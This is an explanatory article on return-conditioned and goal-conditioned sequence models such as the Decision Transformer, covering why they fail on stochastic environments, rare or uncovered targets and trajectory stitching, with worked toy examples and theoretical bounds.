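# Return-conditioned and goal-conditioned sequence models asked for unseen targets

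## How a model is trained to produce the result it is asked for

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from rewards. Most methods estimate how much reward each available action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. Return-conditioned and goal-conditioned models instead take a desired result as part of their input, either a total reward or a state to reach, and output the action that tended to come before that result in past records. A user who wants a high score therefore enters one as the target. Training resembles ordinary classification, with no value estimates to keep stable, and the approach has often performed about as well as more elaborate algorithms on standard benchmarks. Problems arise when the user enters a result that is missing from the records or appears there only because of luck.

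### A small environment and its records

An environment consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions (the choices available in each state) and rewards (the numbers the agent receives after acting). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of it. The *return* is the total reward collected over the episode. The *return-to-go* at a given step is the total reward from that step to the end.

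An example environment has three states, A, B and M. At A, the agent can buy a lottery ticket or walk to M. The ticket gives 3 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and either way the episode ends. Walking earns 1 point. At B, the only action is to walk to M, again for 1 point. M has a lever with settings from 0 to 4. Pulling it gives as many points as the setting and ends the episode. The best possible return from either start, A or B, is 5, which the agent gets by walking to M and pulling the lever to 4.

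In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. The policy, or mix of policies, that generated the data is the *behaviour policy*. Suppose two operators generated the data here, with 100 episodes each. One always started at A, bought a ticket half the time, and left the lever at 0 whenever she walked. The other always started at B and pulled the lever to 3.

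| Episodes | Start | Actions | Rewards | Return | Training examples (return-to-go, state → action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | walk, lever 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | (1, A → walk), (0, M → lever 0) |
| 45 | A | ticket | 0 | 0 | (0, A → ticket) |
| 5 | A | ticket | 3 | 3 | (3, A → ticket) |
| 100 | B | walk, lever 3 | 1, 3 | 4 | (4, B → walk), (3, M → lever 3) |

The last column shows *hindsight relabelling*, which labels each episode with the result it achieved, whatever the operator intended. The first operator may have wanted 5 points every time, but 50 of her episodes demonstrate how to score exactly 1 point from A. Even a very poor episode is therefore a correct training example for its own result. The labels can also be states instead of returns. For example, 150 of the episodes demonstrate how to get to M.

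The simplest model of this kind counts recorded examples. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write its rule as a ratio, the share of recorded segments starting in state *s* and earning the requested return in the requested number of steps that began with action *a*. (The example can drop the number of steps.) At M with 3 points to go, all 100 examples pull the lever to 3, so the model does too. For a state and a return that never occurred together, the ratio is zero over zero. Srivastava and colleagues expected this to happen constantly with limited experience or continuous states, so they trained a neural network to approximate these ratios. They hoped it would generalise as a person would. For example, after hitting a ball a few times and watching its speed, an agent should work out that a harder hit makes it go faster.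 Much of the dispute about the method is over how well the network generalises in this way.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

Relabelling was first used to help programs estimate values. Leslie Kaelbling used it this way in 1993, and hindsight experience replay popularised it in 2017. In 2019 several groups kept the relabelling but stopped estimating values. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed turning rewards from something a network predicts into a command it receives, such as "get so much reward within so much time". Srivastava and colleagues built the first working versions. At about the same time Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, argued that a mediocre trajectory is optimal supervision for matching its own mediocre return, and that a network that has learned to match many returns might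 generalise to larger ones. They also tried conditioning on the advantage (how much better an action is than the state's average), which worked better than conditioning on the raw return, but they acknowledged that a significant gap to the best reinforcement learning algorithms remained.

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced the goal version, called *goal-conditioned supervised learning*. The method labels each action with every later state in the same trajectory, so a 50-step trajectory yields 1,225 training examples.

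In their main form, all of these methods collected new data during training and deliberately asked the agent for more than it had achieved. Schmidhuber suggested, as one option, asking for twice the largest reward so far. Srivastava and colleagues drew each request from a range that began at the average return of the highest-scoring episodes in the agent's memory and ended one standard deviation higher. An overambitious request could waste time, but the resulting episode was still added to the training set, labeled with what the agent had actually achieved. With a fixed dataset, the network can't use new attempts to correct its response to an unfamiliar request.

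Two papers moved the method to fixed datasets. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a small two-layer feedforward network, conditioned on either a goal state or the average reward over the remaining steps. With careful tuning of its size and regularisation, this network matched the transformer across the paper's benchmark suites, though it was comparatively weak on data from random behaviour. The method therefore probably doesn't depend on the transformer. The general name for the return version, *return-conditioned supervised learning*, comes from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022).

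### The Decision Transformer step by step

Training begins with arithmetic. For each step *t* of each trajectory, compute the return-to-go,

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T ,$$

and write the trajectory as a sequence of triples, one for each step, with the return-to-go first, then the state, then the action. An episode from B becomes: 4, B, walk, 3, M, lever 3. The network reads the last *K* triples, and a mask hides everything later than the position it is working on. At each state it predicts the action that came next. Where actions are discrete, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action; where they are continuous, it is the squared error. Emmons and colleagues write the objective for the whole family of methods in one line, with $\omega$ for the outcome, whether return or goal:

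$$\max_\theta \sum_{\text{trajectories}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega).$$

The training loss has no term that favours high returns. Predicting an action that led to a low return reduces the loss as much as predicting one that led to a high return. The standard Decision Transformer is also not trained to predict the results of its actions. Chen and colleagues tried training it to predict states and returns as well, but found no improvement and left that out.

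The history matters, at least on Atari games. Cutting the context length *K* to 1 timestep lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Chen and colleagues suspect that the earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

At test time, the user supplies the first return-to-go and the environment supplies the first state. The network outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the requested return. This repeats until the episode ends. Starting from B with a request for 4, the model walks, receives 1, and arrives at M with 3 still to go. Every training example in that situation pulls the lever that gives 3, so the model does too and reaches the requested total of 4.

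The first requested return is a number, and the procedure doesn't check whether it is achievable. For Atari, Chen and colleagues set it to one or five times the highest return in the dataset, depending on the game. For simulated robots, they mostly used an expert's score.

What would a perfectly trained model do? Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the answer for unlimited data and an unrestricted network. Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *g* for the requested return. The model then chooses *a* with probability

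$$\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)} .$$

The model gives each action its probability in the data, multiplied by how much more often the requested return followed that action than it did on average from the same state. These frequencies depend on what the *behaviour policy*, which generated the data, did afterwards, including its later mistakes.

### Four ways a target can be hard

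A *target* is the result that the user requests at test time, either a return or a goal state. *Coverage* is how often the data contain that result from the given state, and an *out-of-distribution target* is one that rarely or never appears in the data. Targets can be hard for different reasons, and the small environment includes an example of each.

If the agent is asked for 5 points from B, although the best recorded return is 4, it walks to M and arrives with 4 points to go. Its examples at M cover only 0 to go (lever 0) and 3 to go (lever 3). A network that outputs the lever setting as a number might continue the line through these examples to 4. A network that treats the settings as five unrelated labels has never been trained on the label "4" and is unlikely to produce it. Chen and colleagues report some extrapolation beyond the best recorded return on the Atari game Seaquest.

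If the model is asked for 2 points from B, the target falls in a gap within the range of the data, which contain returns of 0, 1, 3 and 4. The model arrives at M with 1 point still to earn. Real datasets have such gaps too. Emmons and colleagues describe a dataset for a simulated hopping robot that mixes only a medium-quality policy and an expert. Interpolation is safer than extrapolation for a lever, but it can be dangerous for a driver. If low-scoring records pass an obstacle on the left and high-scoring ones pass it on the right, a path between the two would hit the obstacle.

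Reaching 4 points from A requires *stitching*, which means combining parts of different trajectories into a route that no single trajectory followed. The data include both the walk from A to M and the pull to 3, but by different operators. No example pairs A with a return of 4, so the counting rule gives no answer at the first step, although the second step would be easy. Stitching matters because good complete trajectories are scarce. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on job scheduling, notes that the chance of random behaviour reproducing one particular trajectory shrinks exponentially with its length. For 20 successive choices between two options, the chance is about one in a million, while each good choice on its own turns up half the time.

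Last, suppose the model is asked for 3 points from A. The data has five examples of this result, which is enough, and the ticket was bought in all five. The formula gives buying the ticket a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, so the model always buys one and averages 0.3 points, whereas walking and leaving the lever at 0 would always earn 1 point. The environment is *stochastic*, meaning that the same action in the same state can have different results, and the model has learned which action the winners took. More data of the same kind would not help, because all the winners would still be ticket-buyers.

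### Dynamic programming, search and recall

*Dynamic programming*, the basis of the standard value-based method, Q-learning, works backwards, computing the value of each action from the values of the states it leads to. The best recorded action at M is worth 3, so walking from A is worth 1 + 3 = 4, while the ticket is worth its average, 0.3, and the agent therefore walks. Since the calculation uses single steps, it doesn't matter that the pulls to 3 came from episodes that began at B. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these methods as stitching implicitly. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers by comparison. However, dynamic programming can't draw on any evidence about lever 4, which nobody pulled, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that its neural-network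 versions are often unstable. In its ordinary form it also maximizes the return, so it can't be asked for exactly 2 points.

*Search* means generating candidate actions or plans at test time, predicting their results, and choosing by comparison with the target. Asked for 4 points from A, a searching agent would consider the ticket (0 or 3 points) and the walk followed by each lever setting (1 to 5 points), and would pick the walk and setting 3. It could also meet requests for 2, 3 or 5, provided that it predicts the results of the untried settings correctly. Search therefore needs generalisation too, but about what follows an action instead of which action goes with a result. Good searchers rarely list every plan. johnswentworth (2022), in the LessWrong forum post *What's General-Purpose Search*, describes people and route-finding algorithms as splitting a problem into subproblems and using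 constraints to rule out most options early. Search also takes computation at test time, and *Searching for Search*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives that as one reason to doubt that transformers learn it, since looking up a memorised answer takes less.

The Decision Transformer's procedure does not generate alternatives or compare their results. But training constrains only the network's outputs, so a large network could in principle have learned to weigh alternatives internally. A model given a target might search for a way to reach it or recall what usually preceded it. Both kinds of model would behave identically when asked for 4 points from B. When asked for 3 points from A, a model that recalls would buy a ticket, while one that searches would walk to M and pull the lever to 2.

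*Retargetability* is how competently a system pursues a new target when only the target changes, and johnswentworth treats it as a key feature of general-purpose search. A return-conditioned model takes a target as input, as such a search would need to, so its competence on targets that are missing from the data, or appear there only by luck, is evidence about whether it does anything like search.

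## Theory: when a result depends on luck

The lottery ticket in the example environment showed that even a perfectly trained model can copy actions that succeeded only by luck. Several mathematical results from 2022 onwards show how much this can reduce performance and when it does no harm.

### What a perfect model computes

Suppose the dataset is unlimited and the network can represent any rule. For a given state *s* and return *g*, training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s, g)$ over the recorded actions. This average has two parts. One is the entropy of the recorded actions (how varied they are), which the network can't affect. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded frequencies and the network's probabilities, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they are equal. A perfect network therefore reproduces $P(a \mid s, g)$, which is the share of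 recorded visits to *s* ending in return *g* that continued with action *a*. Bayes' rule turns this share into the formula from the previous section:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)} .$$

The first factor is habit: how often the behaviour policy took *a* in *s*, for good reasons or bad. The numerator, $P(g \mid s, a)$, reflects luck as well as the effect of the action. The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two actions:

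$$\frac{P(a \mid s, g)}{P(a' \mid s, g)} = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a' \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s, a')} .$$

This formula does not depend on an action's average return. If an action produces *g* half the time, the formula gives the same result whether its other episodes narrowly miss *g* or end with a very low return.

### The gambling example

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the consequences in an environment with one state and three actions. The first action is a slot machine that pays 5 or −15 with equal probability and averages −5. The second is a slot machine that pays 1 or −6 with equal probability and averages −2.5. The third always pays 1. The behaviour policy chose each action with probability one third.

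Suppose the user requests a return of 1. The first machine never pays 1, the second does half the time, and the safe action always does. Across the whole dataset, the share of episodes that return 1 is

$$P(g=1) = \tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12 .$$

The model therefore plays the second machine with probability $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$ and takes the safe action with probability $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$. Its average return is $\tfrac13 \cdot (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \cdot 1 \approx -0.17$, even though the safe action always returns the requested 1.

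If the user requests 5, the highest payoff in the data, only the first machine has ever paid it. The model plays that machine every time and averages −5. The same calculation for every return in the data gives:

| Requested return | First machine | Second machine | Safe action | Average received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 |
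| −15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |

The highest and lowest requests produce identical behaviour. Copying the dataset without a request would average about −2.17, so asking for 1 does better than that and asking for 5 does much worse. None of the requests makes the model take the safe action every time.

The size of the losses doesn't affect the model's choices. If the second machine's bad outcome were −600 instead of −6, the model would still play it a third of the time when asked for 1, and would average about −99. The model's choices do depend heavily on how often the behaviour policy took each action. If that policy had played the second machine 80% of the time and each of the other actions 10%, a model asked for 1 would also play the second machine 80% of the time, and would average −1.8.

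The model fails for different reasons when asked for 5 and when asked for 1. Only the first machine can pay 5, so even a perfect planner told to maximise the chance of receiving exactly 5 would choose it. The problem there is the request, since a user who asks for a large number usually wants a high average, but the method treats the number as an exact result. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example, in which one action has a 1% chance of paying 100 and another always pays 10. A model asked for 100 takes the first and averages 1. In the gambling example, a request for 1 is reasonable, and the data contain an action that always meets it. The model still sometimes gambles, because it plays every action that has produced a 1, in proportion to how often each did so.

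### How much chance can an environment contain?

Most real environments involve some chance, so it would be useful to know how much is tolerable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for a perfectly trained model. Episodes last *H* steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds *H*. Write $f(s)$ for the return that the user or program requests in state *s*, and $J(\pi_f)$ for the average return of the model that receives those requests. The theorem has three assumptions:

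- *Return coverage.* From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earned exactly the requested return.
- *Near determinism.* Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- *Consistency of the request.* The request falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer's procedure.

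Under these assumptions, the average gap between what the user requested and what the model earns satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2 .$$

One part of the bound comes from unusual events at test time. Over *H* steps, the chance of at least one is at most $\epsilon H$, and it can lower the return by at most *H*, which gives $\epsilon H^2$. The rest comes from unusual events in the training data. Some recorded episodes reached the target only because of such an event, and the model copies their actions along with the rest. At each step, these lucky episodes are at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all episodes. But the model is conditioned on reaching the target, and the episodes that did so may be as few as a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, so lucky episodes can make up as much as $\epsilon/\alpha$ of them.

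The bound is therefore useful only when luck is rare compared with success at the requested target. For example, suppose episodes last 10 steps and 1 step in 1,000 has an unusual outcome. If a tenth of the recorded episodes earned the requested return, the bound on the shortfall is 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only a hundredth did, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing. High returns are usually rare, so the guarantee tends to be weakest for the returns users most want to request.

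Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three one-step problems to show that the bound is about as tight as it could be. Each reward in these problems is either fixed or decided by a weighted coin flip. The first problem has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 1 falls short by $1 - \epsilon$ on average, but it had no other action to choose, so this shortfall shows only that the request was unrealistic.

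The second problem offers a choice between a certain reward of $1 - \epsilon$ and a gamble that gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The data contain both choices equally often. When asked for a return of 1, the model gives the certain reward probability zero, because that option never returns exactly 1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the model chooses a gamble worth 0.01 on average over a certain 0.99. Requesting 0.99 would fix this, but the user would have to know that number in advance.

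No request repairs the third problem. A good action pays 1 with probability $1 - \epsilon$, a bad action pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$, and the behaviour policy took the good action only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. If the user asks for 1, the odds of the good action against the bad one are

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon} \cdot \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} = 1 ,$$

so the model picks each half the time. The habit of choosing the bad action exactly offsets the evidence that the good one works. The only other return in the data is 0, and a model asked for 0 takes the bad action almost always. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best request earns an average of 0.5, while dynamic programming would compare the actions' average rewards, 0.99 and 0.01, and take the good one.

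This environment is nearly deterministic, yet the model loses about half of the available reward because the data has poor coverage of the good action. A return of 1 occurs in only about 2% of the episodes, and half of those are lucky results from the bad action. If the behaviour policy had taken each action half the time, a model asked for 1 would choose the good one with probability $1 - \epsilon$, and the loss would be around 1%.

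### When can a model reliably reach a goal?

Paster and colleagues ask a more general question. Their goals can be any statistic of a trajectory, such as its return or its final state. They call a goal *consistently achievable* from a starting state if a model given that goal reaches it every time. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, for a perfectly trained model and a goal that occurs in the data, this is true exactly when

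$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

at every step, where *z* is the goal. The left side is the environment's real behaviour. The right side is its behaviour among only those recorded episodes that ended in *z*. The condition is that selecting the successes leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged.

The proof that this is sufficient takes a few lines. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step *t*. Among the recorded episodes that reached *z*, a trajectory $\tau$ has probability

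$$P(\tau \mid s_0, z) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid h_t, z)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z) .$$

When the model acts in the real environment, the same trajectory has probability

$$P_{\text{model}}(\tau \mid s_0) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid h_t, z)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) .$$

The action terms are identical because training made the model copy them. If the transition terms also match, the two distributions are the same, and every trajectory the model produces reaches *z* because every trajectory in the first distribution did.

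The other direction of the theorem is too strong. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a door to the goal. In the records, the operator used the door 90% of the time in the first room and 50% of the time in the second. The first room then accounts for about 64% of the successes, so selecting the successes changes the transition probabilities from 50–50. But a model given this goal uses the door in both rooms and arrives every time. A reliable goal requires only that selecting the successes not eliminate any transition that can really happen. If a possible transition leads somewhere from which no recorded episode reached the goal, the model will sometimes end up there and miss. Otherwise, the data always contain a way to continue.

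The gambling example fails even this weaker test. Among the episodes that returned 1, the second machine paid out every time, because the selection removed its losses. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy acting in the real environment could have generated this set of episodes, so it makes no sense to treat them as expert demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues prove only that the condition is sufficient, and they state it in terms of information. If the conditioning variable adds no information about the next reward or the next state beyond the history and the current action, the model's average return in the environment equals the average predicted from its training data. They describe the aim as maximising over what the agent controls and averaging over what it doesn't, whereas ordinary return conditioning in effect maximises over both. Both groups apply this idea by replacing the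 raw return with a label that luck does not affect.

### Observing a result and choosing one

The theorems show that the error comes from treating "this result happened" as if it meant "make this result happen". *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with a puzzle called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert was told.

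The model's predictions are exactly right when the expert chooses. It gives each box probability one half before the expert moves, and once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, since each had probability one half, and it still predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The real chance of a prize is one half, because the expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was and the model's random choice is not.

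Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The correction comes from causal inference, where the notation $do(a)$ marks an action that someone sets from outside, so that it has no bearing on anything that came before it. Writing $\theta$ for the location of the prize and *o* for what the box turns out to contain, the chance of a prize is

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac12 .$$

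They then apply the argument to requested goals and returns. Here the hidden factor is the spin of the slot machine. In a record, a return of 1 from the second machine proves that the spin won. When a user requests a return of 1, the spin hasn't happened yet, and the request can't influence it. But the model uses the same formula in both cases, so it chooses actions as though the spin had already won.

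The gambling example is a purer case than prize-or-frog in one respect. Its behaviour policy chose actions at random, independently of the spins, so the data show the true effect of every action. The second machine, for example, pays 1 half the time both in the data and in reality. The error therefore comes entirely from treating the request as an observation.

A Decision Transformer may also have the prize-or-frog problem, because it reads its own past actions as part of the history. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines and an expert who knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time. A model that treated its own earlier plays as the expert's tended to repeat them, and in two of three printed runs of twenty rounds it settled on an inferior machine. A version that treated those plays as interventions explored more and found the best machine in all three. Three runs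 are only an illustration, but the mechanism follows from the mathematics. The problem shrinks when the observations reveal the hidden factor, as a glass box would in prize-or-frog, because the model then has nothing to infer from its own choices.

### The same optimism in control as inference

Researchers had met this error before the Decision Transformer, in a framework called *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. The framework, described in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018), adds a variable to each step that marks it as "optimal", with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward. It then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions were probably taken. Return-conditioned models are similar, but they condition on one exact total reward instead of favouring high rewards in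 general.

In a deterministic environment, the inference reproduces a soft version of ordinary dynamic programming. With chance, the value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\exp V(s')\right]$$

where standard dynamic programming would have the plain average $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ in place of the second term. Here $s'$ is the next state and *V* its value. The exponential lets the best outcome dominate. Applied to the gambling example, the formula gives the first machine a value of about 4.3, against a true average of −5, and gives the safe action its correct value of 1. A policy that follows these values in the framework's usual way, choosing actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q$, plays the first machine about 95% of the time.

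Levine traces the problem to the calculation, which lets the agent control the environment's dynamics as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty. An agent that could influence its luck even slightly would reasonably use that influence to remove the rare disasters from risky actions. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the same assumption as expecting the next state to "conspire" with the agent, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference.

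The standard fix is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let the inference change only the policy. This restores the plain average, and the safe action then gets about 97% of the probability in the gambling example. The theorem of Paster and colleagues likewise requires that assuming success leave the environment's behaviour unchanged. The fix needs a calculation that treats actions and transitions separately, which a return-conditioned model does not have. Its training data are already sorted by result, a single number that combines the effects of choice and chance.

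### More data, larger models and deterministic environments

The one third in the gambling example is the estimate that a perfect network would reach with unlimited data. A small dataset might give 0.28 or 0.37, and more data would bring the estimate closer to one third. A larger network would fit that value more exactly. Neither would bring the estimate to zero, because the network is trained to predict how often the second machine preceded a return of 1, which is one third of the time. Paster and colleagues also found in experiments that extra data did not fix return conditioning.

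Training on the model's own new attempts has a different effect from adding more records of the old kind. Suppose the model acts on the request for 1, records the results and trains again on those alone. The second machine now makes up a third of the data, down from half of the relevant actions. Each round of training halves the second machine's odds against the safe action, so the model picks it with probability 1/3 after the first round, 1/5 after the second and 1/9 after the third. Repeating this removes the influence of the original habits, but it doesn't help a user who asks for 5, since only the first machine can give that result.

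*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses this repeated form of the method in environments with finitely many states, and treats the Decision Transformer as essentially its first round. The rounds converge to optimal behaviour when the environment is deterministic, and under certain conditions they stay near-optimal when it is almost deterministic. In more random environments, the method can be unstable. In one of the paper's examples, the rate of reaching the goal appears to jump when the transition probabilities change by a tiny amount.

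The problem disappears in a deterministic environment. An action taken in a given state always leads to the same reward and next state, so no recorded success involved luck. Suppose the model is in a state from which some recorded episode earned the requested return. Any action it chooses began at least one such episode. Taking that action gives the same reward and next state as in that episode, so the data also contain an episode that earned the remaining return from the new state. The same holds at every step, so the model earns exactly the return the user asked for. Habit still affects which actions it takes, but all the actions it might choose lead to that return. The starting state can be random, because the model sees it before acting.

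Setting $\epsilon = 0$ in the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives the same result, that the shortfall is zero with any coverage at all. But to get the best possible return, the user has to request exactly that return from each starting state, and the data have to contain it. Dynamic programming doesn't require the user to know the best return beforehand.

Paster and colleagues argue that the weakness has stayed hidden because the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, are deterministic or nearly so. Driving and conversation are not deterministic. Even a deterministic environment can appear random to an agent that sees only part of it, as the boxes do to a model that doesn't know where the prize is.

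## Theory: targets the data do not cover

If a return never followed a given state in the data, even perfect training does not determine which action the model should predict there. A return that followed the state only rarely gives the model few examples to learn from. Both problems occur even in deterministic environments.

### Zero divided by zero

The reweighting formula, like the counting rule, gives zero over zero for a return that never followed a given state. Štrupl and colleagues therefore define the conditioned policy only where the requested target has positive probability. They later make it uniform over actions everywhere else, but this is a convention for the proofs, and training does nothing to produce it. When returns are continuous, every exact value has probability zero, so *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probability densities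 instead. It also imposes the formula only where the ratio is well defined.

The training loss has the same gap because it is a sum over recorded examples, so a state and a return that never occurred together contribute nothing to it. Two networks that agree on every recorded pair have the same loss, whatever they do when a user asks for 5 points from B in the lottery-and-lever environment. More data doesn't help if the behaviour policy never produces that return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls a target far above the data an extrapolation request, which the objective does not constrain. The network's output then depends on how it extrapolates from its training examples.

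### Why rare targets are expensive

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the cost of targets that do occur, but seldom. They compare a trained network, $\hat\pi_f$, with the perfectly trained model, $\pi_f$, when both receive the same requests:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\, H^2 \sqrt{2L} .$$

Here *H* is the episode length, and *L* is the network's average error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded action frequencies) over the states and returns in the data. $C_f$ is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the perfect model visits a state to how often that state appears in the data. $\alpha_f$ is the coverage, meaning that in every state at least this fraction of the recorded visits must have ended in the return requested there. Their theorem about chance required coverage only from the starting states.

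The factor $1/\alpha_f$ appears because *L* averages over all returns, while the user asks for one. Suppose the network's action probabilities are off by 0.1 percentage points on average, and 1% of the visits to a state ended in the requested return. If all of the error falls on that return, the probabilities there are off by 10 points. If only 0.1% of the visits ended in the requested return, the network could be completely wrong about it with the same average error.

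With *N* recorded episodes and a finite set of candidate policies, the part of the bound that comes from limited data is proportional to $N^{-1/4}/\alpha_f$. Keeping the same guarantee for a target ten times rarer would take 10,000 times as much data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the fourth root is necessary, so much less data may be enough, but seeing the return even once takes about $1/\alpha_f$ visits on average. The factor $1/\alpha_f$ also multiplies the error that comes from using a network too simple to fit the data, and more data can't reduce that error.

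### Exponentially many episodes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how small $\alpha_f$ can get using a deterministic environment with four states, which we can picture as a starting point, two rooms and an exit. The agent first chooses a room. It gets 1 point for each step it stays in the good room and half a point for each step it stays in the bad room. Leaving either room ends the rewards, so the best plan is to enter the good room and stay there.

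The behaviour policy picks each room half the time. It then stays with probability 0.1 per step in the good room and 0.5 in the bad one. Earning *k* points takes *k* stays in the good room, which happens with probability $0.1^k$, or $2k$ stays in the bad room, which happens with probability $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. After that the agent must leave, with probability 0.9 or 0.5. Among the episodes that earned *k* points, the odds of the good room against the bad one are therefore

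$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.1^k}{0.5 \cdot 0.25^k} = 1.8 \times 0.4^k .$$

| Requested return | Probability that the model enters the good room |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 2% |
| more than H/2 | 100% |

With a target return of 0, the model favours the good room but then leaves it immediately and gets no reward. Raising the target above 0 makes the initial choice of room worse, because the behaviour policy rarely stayed in the good room long enough to collect much reward. The choice improves only when the target exceeds the maximum return from the bad room, about half the episode length.

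In episodes of 20 steps, the bad room gives at most 9.5 points, so only the good room can satisfy a request for 10. About one episode in 22 billion earns 10 points. Even with such episodes in the data, the model would score only 10 of a possible 19 points. In general, learning a useful target takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes.

Dynamic programming requires only data showing that staying in the good room gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same room. About 5% of the episodes include such a stay, so a hundred episodes would be plenty. Because the rules are the same at every step, one recorded stay is evidence about all later ones. Working backwards then gives 19 points for the good room and 9.5 for the bad one.

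### A route that no episode followed

The right target exists but is very rare in the four-state environment, whereas no amount of data would supply it in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' stitching counterexample. The counterexample has the same structure as asking for 4 points from A in the lottery-and-lever environment, reduced to two steps. Two starting points, X and Y, both lead to a junction, where a good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad action gives 0.

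Suppose each of two sources supplies 100 episodes. The first always starts at X, goes to the junction half the time and somewhere worthless the other half, and always takes the bad action at the junction. The second always starts at Y, goes to the junction and takes the good action. The data thus show how to get from X to the junction and how to earn 1 point there. Starting at X, the possible requests give the following results:

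| Request at X | Request at the junction | What happens | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No episode from X earned 1, so the model has no answer | undefined |
| 0 | 0 | Reaches the junction half the time, takes the bad action | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Reaches the junction half the time, takes the good action | 0.5 |
| none (copying the data) | none | Reaches the junction half the time, takes the good action in two cases out of three | 0.33 |

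Dynamic programming, which values the junction by the best action recorded there, earns 1.

Only the requests in the third row get some benefit from the second source, and they break the Decision Transformer's procedure, which changes the request only by the rewards received. No choice of requests does better than 0.5, and a model that reads its whole history can't reach even that. All 50 episodes that reached the junction from X took the bad action, so a request for 1 after that history is again undefined. Context helped the Decision Transformer on Atari, but it hurts here because it identifies the source that the model is continuing.

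A neural network might still extrapolate to the right action at X, although Brandfonbrener and colleagues did not see this in their controlled experiments.

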